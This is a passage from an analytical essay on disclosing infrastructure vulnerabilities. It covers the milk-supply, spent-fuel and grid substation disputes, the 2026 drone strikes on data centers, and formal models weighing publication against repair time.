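That gives a 72% chance of ten quiet years if the paper had no effect and a 51% chance if it doubled the danger. Someone who first thought the two equally likely would still see a 42% chance that the paper had doubled the danger after ten quiet years. It would take about 90 quiet years to make no effect 20 times as likely as a doubling.

Even this overstates the strength of the evidence. One of Leitenberg's two cases involved a salad bar, and the other involved baked goods that a laboratory worker gave to colleagues. Attacks on the milk supply are rarer than attacks on food in general, so a decade without one shows even less.

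If publication had made attacks ten times as common, the chance of ten years without one would have been only about 4%. The lack of attacks is therefore strong evidence that publishing a paper doesn't make them far more common, but publication may still raise a small risk somewhat. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, even that increase might be a good reason not to publish.

The absence of attacks has other possible explanations. Perhaps the industry had fixed the problem, as Detlefsen maintained, or no capable group was interested, or the plan would never have worked. An attack alone would not have shown whether the paper helped, either. Even if the paper had doubled the rate of attacks, half of those that followed would have happened without it, and nobody could tell which half unless the attackers had kept a copy of the paper or mentioned it. Repairs are more informative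 to look for because they usually leave better records than attacks that never happened.

### A report in two versions

Spent nuclear fuel is still hot and radioactive when it leaves a reactor, so power plants keep it under water in pools for years. Congress asked the National Academies to study how well this storage would withstand a terrorist attack and to produce both a classified report and an unclassified public summary. The panel delivered the classified version in July 2004, and the public one came out on April 6, 2005.

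About three weeks before the public version of the report appeared, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released comments criticizing it. The director of the study called the comments "incomplete and less-than-accurate", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The public version of the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) kept every finding and recommendation, but a note to readers explains that the panel reworded some of them and removed information that might let terrorists exploit a weakness. The published text was still alarming, because it included the panel's unanimous conclusion that an attack on a storage pool might release large quantities of radioactive material. It also included useful recommendations. The panel advised rearranging the fuel to spread its heat more evenly, which it thought every plant could probably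 do quickly and at little cost, and weighing the cost of a backup cooling system. It asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to analyze the plants one by one, but it had not reviewed individual plants itself, so it could not have told an attacker which were weakest.

The panel also found that secrecy was hindering repairs. Security rules appeared to stop the commission from sharing valuable information with nuclear plant operators, who would have to make the changes.

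It is hard to credit the public version with any particular repair, because the commission had already had the same recommendations in classified form for nine months. The public version could still add pressure and inform people without a clearance. Congress returned to the subject after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when it requested the study that became the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, part of which deals with plant security. No attack on an American fuel pool is publicly known. The redaction may have worked, but it is also possible that nobody was trying, or that the pools were too hard to attack whatever anyone had read. The panel noted that some of its scenarios would take a high level of skill or luck.

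### The study of critical substations

Of the four disputes, the 2014 one over the power grid has the best-documented repair. It began with another National Academies report, which the panel finished in 2007 and the Department of Homeland Security classified in full. The department cleared it only in 2012, when the Academies said its key findings were still "highly relevant", according to the National Academies' *Electric Power Grid Inherently Vulnerable to Terrorist Attacks*. The presidents of two of the academies regretted the delay and argued that openness was needed to speed up protection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years*.

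Within months of the release, Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), told staff to identify the country's critical substations and simulate their loss. He later said the purpose was to check the Academies' report and a 1981 government audit. Publishing the report had thus quickly led a regulator to act, and the five years it was classified may have delayed that work. The audit had drawn attention to poor preparation for electrical emergencies three decades earlier, but the problem remained.

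In April 2013, while the staff were working on this, someone shot at a substation in California and disabled it. The law firm Van Ness Feldman notes that FERC took no immediate regulatory action. In February 2014 Wellinghoff, who had left FERC by then, discussed the attack in a series of press interviews, and four senators wrote to ask whether the grid was protected. On March 7 FERC ordered new standards for physical security.

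A few days later, The Wall Street Journal's story on the leaked study reported that attackers could black out the whole country by destroying a small number of substations. Inside Energy & Environment's *FERC Acknowledges Physical Security Risks to Bulk Power System* (2014) describes how Cheryl LaFleur, the acting chairman, criticized the newspaper on March 12. Officials had complained more generally that public statements about the grid's security "do nothing to improve security, rather they jeopardize it". Hunton's *Issues with Development of NERC Physical Security Standards* quotes this complaint and notes that there had been little public debate about the subject before the press covered it.

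The first half of that complaint was wrong. Officials had known about the attack for ten months without issuing an order, and they issued one after about a month of press coverage. But the order came before the story about the study, so that story can't have prompted it. The news that an attack had happened, and that no rule required utilities to guard against another, was enough to prompt the order.

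Utilities had until November 2016, 32 months after the order, to comply in full. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) judged that the grid was probably more secure than it had been five years earlier, though not necessarily as secure as the industry's own risk assessments required. Auditors had found no major failures, but their detailed findings are confidential, so outsiders mostly cannot verify this.

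Meanwhile, the Energy Department's inspector general investigated how the study had got out, and the resulting *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) called FERC's controls "severely lacking". Staff had shown the study to industry and government officials without asking for a classification review, and some who saw it had not signed a nondisclosure agreement. A senior FERC official had written that the study would make "a very nice road map" for someone planning attacks. Wellinghoff denied releasing specifics, and said the material came from public sources and that utilities needed it to fix their substations.

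Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014) reported that the inspector general had warned in April 2014 that the study should have been classified. In August the Energy Department ruled that it was not classified. The dire results depended on peak output, the failure of every safety system and no ability to rebuild, and even then some areas would have kept their power. The inspector general remarked that FERC's staff had discredited their own analysis in arguing for this ruling, because they called the results hypothetical after describing them as potentially devastating when they wanted utilities to act. Warnings about infrastructure are hard to judge because the people who know most about a danger often have a reason to exaggerate it or play it down.

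Officials also feared that classifying the study would stop them from sharing it with utilities, which would slow repairs. The inspector general answered that the government could give industry staff security clearances. For sensitive but unclassified information, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that there was apparently no penalty for former officials, or people who had never worked for the government, who disclosed it. Senator Lisa Murkowski had already called for action against such releases in a floor speech printed in the Congressional Record (2014). The following year Congress passed the FAST Act, a transport law that exempted a category of sensitive grid information from public records requests. The act also contained provisions on grid emergencies, which appear in Energy Policy Update's *Report on US electric grid physical security* (2018).

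In this case, an attack did follow. In September 2016, someone shot at a substation in Utah, reportedly leaving 13,000 customers without power for up to eight hours. The substation was too small to fall under the new standard, so a study of nationally critical substations is unlikely to have led anyone to it. If publicity played any part, it was more likely the coverage of the California attack. That coverage showed that such an attack was possible, and it also led to the new standard.

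### What carries over to AI data centers

The details that officials most wanted to withhold did not lead to a documented repair in any of these four disputes. The fiber map stayed private and the milk paper was published in full, but neither led to one. The nuclear panel could publish all of its recommendations without the exploitable details, and general news reports led to the grid standard. Four cases are a small sample, and they are famous because people fought over them, but they suggest that a writer on data centers can usually press for repairs while describing weaknesses only in general terms.

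Other lessons apply less well to AI data centers, partly because there are so few large ones. The United States has about 45,000 transmission substations, according to Physics Today, so identifying the critical ones saves an attacker a lot of searching. Epoch AI's database has 96 sites, most of them enormous, so a list of the biggest helps an attacker much less. But RAND expected an attacker who lacked information about one target to move on to another, and a rival that wants to slow one company's AI work may have only a handful of sites to choose from. That rival would have more reason to keep looking for the missing information, so details about the inside of each site are more worth protecting than RAND's results for infrastructure in general suggest.

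Data centers also go up quickly, often in less than the 32 months it took to bring the grid standard fully into force. The Academies' grid report sat classified for five years, and a warning that took as long to clear would come too late for the data centers built in the meantime. Speed helps defenders in one way, because a published description of a site that keeps expanding soon goes out of date, although its location and grid connection don't change.

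The grid had a regulator that could order a mandatory standard, and that had shown its analysis to utilities behind closed doors and collected 103 nondisclosure agreements from industry. No agency is in that position for data centers. Private ownership alone doesn't explain the difference, because private companies also own much of the grid and the dairy industry. The milk dispute may be the closer precedent, because its guidelines were voluntary and the public can't check the industry's claim that it has dealt with the problem.

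The objectors in all four disputes were thinking mainly of terrorists. The main threat to AI data centers is a rival state, which has less to learn from published material. Years without attacks are also even harder to interpret when the threat is a state. The calculation for the milk paper assumed that attacks come at random at a steady rate, but a government may know for a decade how to disable a rival's data center and do nothing until there is a war. A decade without attacks would then reflect relations between the two governments, and would be almost no evidence of what either had learned from reading.

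## What attackers knew in the data center strikes of 2026

After years of quiet, data centers came under attack in 2026. Iran attacked two in the Gulf in March, and by October Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other's. All three governments have intelligence services and were already at war, so they should have needed published work less than almost anyone. But because these attacks actually happened, we can compare what the attackers had to know with what anyone could have read beforehand.

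An attack from the air takes less knowledge than sabotage from the inside. The attacker has to choose a building, find it, send a weapon that can reach it and judge the damage.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Banking systems, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf failed for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). Small Wars Journal reports that drones also struck a third AWS site, in Bahrain, but Desmarais, in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, attributes the damage there to debris from another attack. If debris caused the damage, Iran needed no information about the Bahrain site.

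The attackers may have known little about what the two Emirati data centers were used for. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) told state media that it wanted to identify the centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If that was true, Iran attacked without knowing whose data was inside, which is hard for an outsider to learn. The explanation may have been an excuse, but even then, the centers' American ownership, which anyone could have looked up, seems to have been reason enough to attack.

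AWS published much of what an attacker would want to know after a strike. It described the damage in an alert to customers, and in September it announced that it could not restore access to data stored only at two of the facilities, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* recounts. An Iranian officer could read the same notices, but keeping them secret would have been hard to justify because customers had to decide whether to rebuild from backups or keep waiting.

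Limits on satellite images came too late to protect these two sites. Planet Labs, an American company that sells such images, began delaying its new pictures of the region after the war started, to keep adversaries from using them. A delay can hide fresh damage or a newly arrived truck, but not a building that has stood for years, because older pictures of it are already in circulation. The delay may have made it harder for Iran to assess some of its strikes, but probably not the ones on AWS, whose customers were reporting failures within hours. The delay also made it harder for journalists to check what either side claimed to have hit.

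### The Tasnim list

Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the IRGC, later published a list of about 30 sites it called "enemy technology infrastructure". Small Wars Journal, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the number as 29, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Many were corporate offices, but the list also included the two data centers Iran had already hit.

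Desmarais reports that Tasnim justified most of the entries by citing the site's role in AI development or cloud computing in the region. Tasnim singled out four offices for allegedly providing infrastructure to "military entities". These claims concern who owns a site and what it does, not its weaknesses. Whoever compiled the list could have found most of the information in company websites, press releases and news about government contracts.

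The list was probably meant as a threat to frighten companies and the governments that host them, since an army that wanted surprise would not have published it. If so, its value to Iran came from being public, and newspapers that covered it helped deliver the threat. They also had a good reason to cover it, because people who worked at those sites needed to know. Euronews, which published Desmarais's article, also printed a screenshot of the list with a translation. Iran learned nothing new from this, but a sympathizer who doesn't read Persian could now use the list. Naming only the companies and cities would have warned the staff almost as well.

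### The Stargate video

On April 3, an Iranian military spokesman, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center in Abu Dhabi built for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* says the video zooms in on Google Maps to what looks like empty desert. A caption reads "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The video then shows the entire data center in what looks like a night-vision image of the area.

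Google may have hidden the site, as alleged in the caption, or its map may show a photograph taken before the site was built. Online maps often use pictures that are months or years old, and data centers go up quickly. Either way, the gap in one map did not keep Iran from finding the site. The source of the second picture is unknown, but it could be an Iranian satellite, a friendly government or a commercial seller.

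Iran easily found Stargate UAE but may not have been able to destroy it. Tom's Hardware asked why Iran had not already hit the site during a month of fighting if it could, and suggested that the drones that reached the AWS buildings might have been lucky to get past the Gulf states' defenses. Iran may also have had a political reason to wait. Zolfaghari made the attack conditional on the United States carrying out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants, and Iran could use the site as leverage only while it was still standing.

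### Why large data centers are hard to hide

Epoch AI does the same kind of work as the makers of the Iranian video, but routinely, for its Frontier Data Centers Hub. Its researchers locate each lead on a satellite image, then buy newer images to follow the construction. They roughly estimate the site's power use from the cooling equipment outside the buildings, and check the estimate against permits, which can show, for example, how many backup generators the owner has asked to install.

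Epoch AI wants people who argue about AI policy to see how fast computing capacity is really growing. An image can show, for example, that a building promised for this year still has only a foundation. A foreign government can make the same check with better cameras.

A data center's size makes it even harder to hide. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, while the first plan for Stargate UAE called for a campus of ten square miles. The campus would cover nearly 2,800 times the floor area of an average data center. The Emirates were reportedly reviewing the plan by September.

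Epoch AI's central estimate is that its hub omits about half of the world's AI computing capacity. A site's absence from the hub doesn't mean it is hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, has a limited budget and publishes only what it can support. A government interested in one country can search much more thoroughly. Companies can still keep secret what is inside a building, but in October it emerged that one company had revealed some of this information years earlier.

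### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a campaign of strikes on data centers before Ukraine did. A strike in July damaged a major data center in Kyiv and forced several internet providers to suspend some or all of their service, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. More attacks followed from mid-September. On September 25, Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that houses a data center of the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. A day later they hit a data center in another office building, and several television channels went off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both strikes.

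Each of these data centers shared an ordinary building with other tenants, which made them far easier to overlook than Stargate but did not protect them. A company that rents out server space has to tell its customers where the servers are, so an ordinary exterior probably hides little from an intelligence service.

Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026) reports that on October 6, Russia's Defense Ministry named four data centers it had struck and said the aim was to weaken Ukraine's communications and disrupt military logistics and the control of troops. On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a Datagroup site, and the company said it could not restore operations there, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

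Ukraine retaliated mainly against Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine and many everyday online services. On the night of October 7 to 8, drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down completely. A second strike disabled part of a site in Kaluga. Yandex said this happened on the morning of October 8, in a statement quoted in ComNews' *Хоть под землю провались* (2026), a Russian trade editor's column on protecting data centers from drones. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026), dates it a day later. On October 11, drones shut down a third site, in Vladimir. By October 23, they had also hit a data center belonging to the bank Sber and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Experts quoted in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*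 (2026) expected restoration to take months or years.

Ukraine didn't need think tank reports to get the idea of attacking data centers, because Russia had already been hitting that kind of target for weeks. Kyiv called its strikes retaliation for those attacks. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that data centers had not previously been part of Ukraine's campaign against Russian business infrastructure.

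The vulnerability of Russian data centers was also public knowledge. In 2023, Russian media reported that some companies were considering moving data east of the Urals, partly because of drone attacks on Moscow. A month before the Yandex strikes, The Record reported that operators were preparing to spend more on physical defenses, and that much of the country's capacity was around Moscow and St. Petersburg, within reach of Ukrainian drones. A Ukrainian planner could have learned from such reports that work on the defenses had only begun, but Ukraine already knew where its drones could fly.

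### What Yandex had published

Yandex had helped outsiders find its data centers. Its undated web page *Energy efficiency* lists the towns where they stand, alongside figures on how efficiently they use electricity. The Russian press had covered the growth of the Vladimir site, and the day after the third strike a ComNews column repeated the site's cost and capacity and mentioned plans for a much larger site. Companies publish such facts to impress customers and investors, and in peacetime they have little reason to withhold them.

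Of the 2026 attackers, Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the FP-1 drone, came closest to citing the public record. It announced that its drones had hit the Kaluga site, which it described as Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts (Xinhua, *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). But Fire Point posted the figure after the strike, to show how much the strike mattered, and could have looked it up that morning.

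Satellites can't see Yandex's supercomputers, so attackers would need another source to locate them. In 2021, Yandex announced that three of its machines were among the most powerful in the world. The announcement, reprinted in EWDN's *Yandex supercomputers top entries from Russia and Eastern Europe*, is mostly about speed and rankings, the highest of which was 19th. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Yandex's own post for the machines' locations and adds that all three were in data centers that Ukraine struck. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) places two of them at Sasovo, the first site hit.

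This looks like a planner working from Yandex's announcement, but coincidence could explain it too. Yandex had six data centers in Russia, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, and the supercomputers were in two of them. Suppose Ukraine had picked three of the six at random. There are

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to choose three sites, and four of them include both of the sites with supercomputers. The chance of hitting both by accident was therefore one in five. If Ukraine was deliberately after the supercomputers, it would almost certainly have hit both, so the pattern favors that explanation by a factor of about five at most. Even that is generous, because a planner who simply wanted the biggest or most accessible sites might have chosen the same three.

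If Ukraine was targeting the supercomputers, the announcement would have been more useful to it than any address, because it would have saved the work of learning about them from a spy or an intercepted message. The company published it before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and could not take the information back once the drone attacks began.

After the attacks, however, Yandex moved the three supercomputers to new sites, according to *Три суперкомпьютера "Яндекса" перенесены на новые площадки* from Радио Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Russian service. The move suggests that much of the hardware survived. It also means that the announcement no longer shows where the machines are. Owners can move equipment out of a building whose location is known and then disclose less about it.

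### Blurred maps

Russia had already tried to keep targets off its maps. In December 2024 a Moscow court ordered Yandex to remove or retouch images of an oil refinery that Ukrainian drones had attacked four times that year, as Meduza's *Russian court orders Yandex to remove maps and photos of oil refinery* (2025) reports. By June 2026 the Swedish broadcaster SVT and its partners had found 119 blurred areas on Yandex's maps of western Russia, which had none in 2018. Thirty-one of these areas contained companies connected with weapons production.

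InternetUA's *Yandex почав приховувати військові об’єкти в Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, gives two experts' opinions on Yandex's blurring of military sites in Russia. Johan Huovinen, who teaches military strategy at the Swedish Defence University, thought the blurring was meant to make it harder for Ukraine to select targets, because planners study building types, antennas and other equipment. Matt Korda, an American nuclear weapons specialist, thought it was not worth the effort, because analysts can buy images elsewhere, hostile states have their own satellites, and a blur draws attention to what is under it.

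The investigation supports Korda. SVT's journalists found the blurred areas with an image analysis tool, so the attempt to hide 119 places had marked them in a way a computer could detect. The blurring was an imperfect guide, since one of the areas contained a lingerie shop. But Huovinen has a point about detail. Only a sharp picture helps someone who knows a site exists work out what each part of it does, so blurring a free map withholds that detail from anyone with no other source of pictures.

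In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex had used a cruder method, covering a missile site near Finland with a copied patch of forest on its maps. Western map services still showed the site, and a Finnish analyst called the concealment self-defeating, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's most-used map app is erasing a Baltic missile site*.

On October 8, hours after the first strike, journalists noticed that Yandex had also blurred all four data centers of its own cloud platform on its maps, and that searching for their addresses no longer showed what was there. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine relayed this in *"Яндекс" приховав на картах дата-центри у чотирьох областях РФ* and added that nobody knew when the blurring had happened. Three days later, drones hit the data center in Vladimir, one of the four. Ukraine had probably had its coordinates for a long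 time by then, so we can't learn much from this case about whether blurring it years earlier would have helped. The case does show that blurring a well-known site in the middle of a campaign does not stop a government that has already decided to attack it.

### Americans who posted addresses

On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack US-linked data centers in the Middle East if the United States resumed its strikes. He predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*) and said that no American family's investments would escape the effects.

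Iran's argument had changed since March, when the IRGC cited the enemy's military activities to justify its strikes on ordinary cloud data centers. Rezaei was now threatening AI data centers on the grounds that their loss would damage American savings. This fits Bostrom's worry that public debate reveals which losses a country fears most. But the most likely sources of Rezaei's belief are stock prices and business news about the AI boom, which rules on discussing vulnerabilities would not cover.

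Many Americans responded with jokes to Iran's threat to attack US data centers abroad. Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, describes many posts urging Iran to attack, some of which gave the location of a data center near the writer's home. One viral reply also gave the building's size. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reports that Iran said it had already drawn up a list of American economic targets, by which it meant targets in its own region.

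The posts were of almost no use to Iran. Rezaei wasn't threatening sites in the United States, and anyone can find the address of a large building there in a permit or on a map. The posts might matter slightly more to a lone attacker in the United States, who could mistake a joke for encouragement. A foreign intelligence service looking for people with a grudge against a particular site might also be more interested in who wrote the posts than in the addresses. People can express most of that hostility lawfully. In the November elections, according to Landymore, voters supported all but one of 41 local ballot measures on restricting AI data centers.

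### The arson attacks in Berlin

Germans have already argued about whether public maps help domestic saboteurs. In September 2025, arsonists set fire to power lines in southeast Berlin, and about 50,000 customers lost electricity. An anonymous letter claimed the real target was a nearby technology park. In January 2026, another arson attack cut off about 45,000 households in southwest Berlin, some of them for days in freezing weather. German politicians argued that information published online made such attacks easier, and the federal government promised to cut back the rules that require infrastructure data to be public.

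The claim that public discussion helps attackers is more plausible for small groups of arsonists than for the attackers in the Gulf, because arsonists have no satellites and are among the attackers who gain most from other people's work. Anyone walking past can see an overhead line, but not how many homes depend on it or whether the grid can route power around it. A network map might show both, and RAND's study of federal maps made an exception for this kind of choke point.

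Still, the map's availability doesn't show that the arsonists used it. They could have watched the site, read about earlier attacks or known someone in the trade. To settle the matter, investigators would have to find the map on a suspect's computer or hear about it from a suspect. Cutting back the rules would also cause problems whether or not the claim is true, because builders need to know where cables run before they dig, and residents need to see the grid to question its weak spots. A law could keep the routes available to people who need them and restrict the analysis of what would fail.

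### No strike traced to a published analysis

No published account of the Gulf, Russian or Ukrainian strikes traces an attack to a published analysis of data center weaknesses, and no public investigation seems to have looked for such a link. In their statements, the attackers mention ownership, military use, size and revenge. For the first three, an attacker could have used public facts about location and importance, and in the Yandex case the attacker may well have done so. But those facts came from companies' descriptions of their own sites rather than from researchers' warnings.

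States at war chose and found data centers without any visible help from the literature on their vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence that planners didn't use it, since armies don't publish their target files. Zawahiri's message about biological weapons became public only because a journalist happened to buy the computer it was on, and comparable files from Tehran, Moscow or Kyiv may not appear for decades. Until they do, we can't rule out that some planners read the literature.

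The strikes are an even poorer guide to covert attacks. Someone launching a drone or missile from outside does not need to know who supplies a component or which employee is in debt, but someone planning to tamper with equipment or bribe a technician needs that kind of information. Smoke and failed payments also made each of these strikes public within hours, whereas a tampered part might be mistaken for an ordinary fault, so a successful act of sabotage in 2026 could be missing from the record.

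## Whether repair is faster than exploitation

Covert attackers leave so few traces that the record may never show what they learned from reading. Someone who has found a weakness still has to decide whether to publish it, weighing how much publication would help attackers against how much it would help the people who can fix it. Several formal models make this comparison, and although they contain no facts about data centers, they show which facts would change the answer.

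### Swire's two variables

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy official in the Clinton administration, proposed a model of when each is right in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Its two variables are how much disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases.

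| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a real trade-off | Military: keep it secret |

The first case is named after open-source software, whose code anyone may read. Such software differs from a military base partly because attackers can try it again and again. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but after that the trespasser's friends know to walk around it and may post its location online. The defender can restore the surprise by digging several pits, or by filling in old ones and digging new ones between attacks. A hidden camera stays useful for longer because an intruder can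 walk past it without learning that it is there.

Swire says a defense has high "uniqueness" when each attack on it resembles a first attack. A hacker can test a mass-market program thousands of times with almost no effort, so its uniqueness is low and hiding its design achieves little. Soldiers who storm a base and fail may not get a second chance, so hidden traps protect the base well.

Software and bases also differ in who makes the repair. A commander can tell trusted subordinates about a weakness and order them to fix it. A software company often has many users, cannot make them install an update, and cannot reach only the honest ones, so it may have to warn everyone.

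A physical attack on an AI data center, like one on a military base, is expensive and risky, and the attacker may get only one try, so secrecy about the inside of the building can help. But data centers, like software, have many owners and no commander, and no agency can order all of them to make a repair. Disclosure could therefore help both attackers and defenders a lot, which makes this a case of information sharing, the hardest of the four cases because neither slogan is enough to decide it.

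Some parts of a site are also more standardized than others. An attacker can practice against its digital systems from far away, or buy the same equipment and experiment at home. If dozens of operators use the same component, what an attacker learns at one site works at the next, whereas a floor plan helps against only one building.

An operator or agency that declares its own weaknesses to be a military case deserves some skepticism. In the 2001 draft, Swire expected government agencies, which don't face market competition, to keep more secret than is good for security, and companies with monopoly power to do the same.

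In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Adam Shostack, a computer security specialist, admired Swire's model but doubted that anyone could fill in its values. One variable, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A defender who sets L too low will expect attackers to need weeks for something they have already worked out.

It is just as hard to tell what attackers know before a disclosure. Swire had compared the belief that they know everything to a strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, in which share prices already reflect all public and private information. Shostack answered that attackers need only enough information, not all of it. They can get it from public sources, restricted exchanges between companies, or an underground market, though outsiders can't see how well that market works. Swire replied that if attackers need only enough information, there is less reason to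 withhold it. RAND's researchers had similarly expected most attackers to settle for a plan that was good enough. But the argument doesn't cover an attacker who lacks only one fact and would benefit greatly from learning it.

### When a repair reveals the weakness

Attackers can learn from what defenders do as well as what they publish. A new fence, a guard post or months of construction may be visible from the road.

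The political scientist Robert Powell analyzed this problem in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007). In his game, which Hausken summarizes in *Choosing what to protect*, a defender divides resources between two assets, and only the defender knows how vulnerable the first one is. The defender moves first, so the attacker can draw conclusions from the division before choosing a target.

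Some invented numbers show the dilemma. Suppose an attack on site B would succeed 60% of the time. There is a three in four chance that site A is sound, in which case an attack on it would succeed 40% of the time. There is a one in four chance that A is weak, and then an attack would succeed 90% of the time. An attacker who can't tell which is true expects a success rate at A of

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 90% = 52.5%,

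and so attacks B. Now suppose A really is weak, and the defender moves guards there from B. This lowers A's figure to 70% and raises B's to 65%. The attacker notices the guards, concludes that A is weak, and attacks it with a 70% chance of success. The defender strengthened the right site and raised the danger from 60% to 70%.

Powell found that the answer depends on how well extra spending works at weak sites. If they are no easier to improve than strong ones, the defender generally does best to divide its resources the same way regardless of what it knows. If weak sites are easier to improve, reinforcing them can be worthwhile even though it signals their weakness. In the example, the defender might have enough money to lower A's figure from 90% to 50% without taking guards from B. The attacker would then learn the secret but still prefer B, so a visible repair is most dangerous when it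 is partial.

Owners could avoid the signal by all making the same upgrade. If a standard applies to every AI data center, construction at one of them shows only that its owner is following the rule. This would waste some money at sites that were already sound. Publicity about the work also needs care. Richter (2025) reports in *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management* that research by Kyle Hunt of the University at Buffalo suggests that announcing new defenses, such as better baggage scanners, can show attackers which places are defended and how. A regulator could publish a data center standard without disclosing which sites already meet it.

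A repair at one site can also move the danger to another. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants. The defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended, and may even prefer to keep a weakness it could fix for free, because the repair could send the attacker somewhere more valuable. In the model, the defender would also rather allocate resources centrally than location by location. Data center owners decide separately, and none has a reason to consider where a deterred attacker will go next.

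### A worked example

None of these models includes the time a repair takes. The example below does, but all its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose adversaries attempt to attack a group of similar data centers at an average rate of *a* per year, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If nobody learns of the weakness and nobody repairs it, the expected number of successful attacks in *H* years is

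*a* × *s* × *H*.

Publishing the weakness adds *d* attempts per year. It also leads owners to make repairs, and after a repair time of *T* years the chance of success falls to *s′*. The expected number is then

(*a* + *d*) × [*s* × *T* + *s′* × (*H* − *T*)].

Let *a* be 0.01, or one attempt per century, and let *d* be 0.005, so that publication makes attempts 50% more common. Let *s* be 0.8, *s′* be 0.2, and *H* be ten years. A private warning to the owners adds no attempts, so in that case *d* is zero.

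| What the finder does | Repair time | Expected successful attacks in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | No repair | 0.080 |
| Publishes | 1 year | 0.039 |
| Publishes | 8 years | 0.102 |
| Warns owners privately | 1 year | 0.026 |

Publication halves the danger if owners make the repair within a year, but increases it by more than a quarter if they take eight years. The break-even point is about 5.6 years. The private warning reduces the danger more than publication does, provided that owners act on it. The two are equally effective if owners take about 3.2 years to respond to a private warning but only one year to respond to a public one. Publication always adds attempts, so it is justified only if it shortens the repair time *T* enough to offset them.

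Publication does net harm if it attracts too many attackers, however fast the repair. In the example, a repair makes each attack a quarter as likely to succeed, so successful attacks increase if publication more than quadruples the number of attempts, even if owners finish the repair the same day.

The comparison with silence also overstates the benefit of publication, because owners sometimes find a weakness by themselves. If they would have found and repaired this one after five years anyway, silence would lead to 0.050 successful attacks instead of 0.080. Publication would then reduce successful attacks only if it led to a repair within about 2.2 years.

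Leaving out the method changes the result in the other direction. Suppose a general warning adds only 0.001 attempts per year. With a one-year repair, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 0.039 to 0.029, and the break-even point rises to 8.8 years. These figures hold only if owners can make the repair without the missing details. Nisovotsev and Thursby, who built a game model of software disclosure, report an argument that software users often can't, because every user's system is set up differently and a simple announcement doesn't tell them whether they are in danger. Data center owners might have the same difficulty, but there are far fewer of them, and someone could send them the details privately.

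Like the milk calculation, the formula assumes a steady rate of attempts, so it doesn't fit a state that would attack only in a war. Against such a state, the value of a public warning depends on whether owners finish the repair before the war starts. An early warning could be worth more than the formula suggests, and a late one could do more harm than good.

### What software shows about the two terms

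Researchers can measure both *T* and *d* for software, because companies date their patches and security firms record attacks.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) is the classic study of repair time. It used records from CERT, a center that coordinates disclosures, and from the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

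If the chance of a patch is otherwise steady, this would cut the average wait to about 40% of its previous length. That is a large effect, but it isn't always enough in the worked example. If a private warning led to a repair in two and a half years and publication led to one in one year, the private warning would still be slightly better, with 0.035 successful attacks compared with 0.039. Publication would be better only if repair after a private warning took more than about 4.2 years. The study also measured when vendors released patches, which users still had to install.

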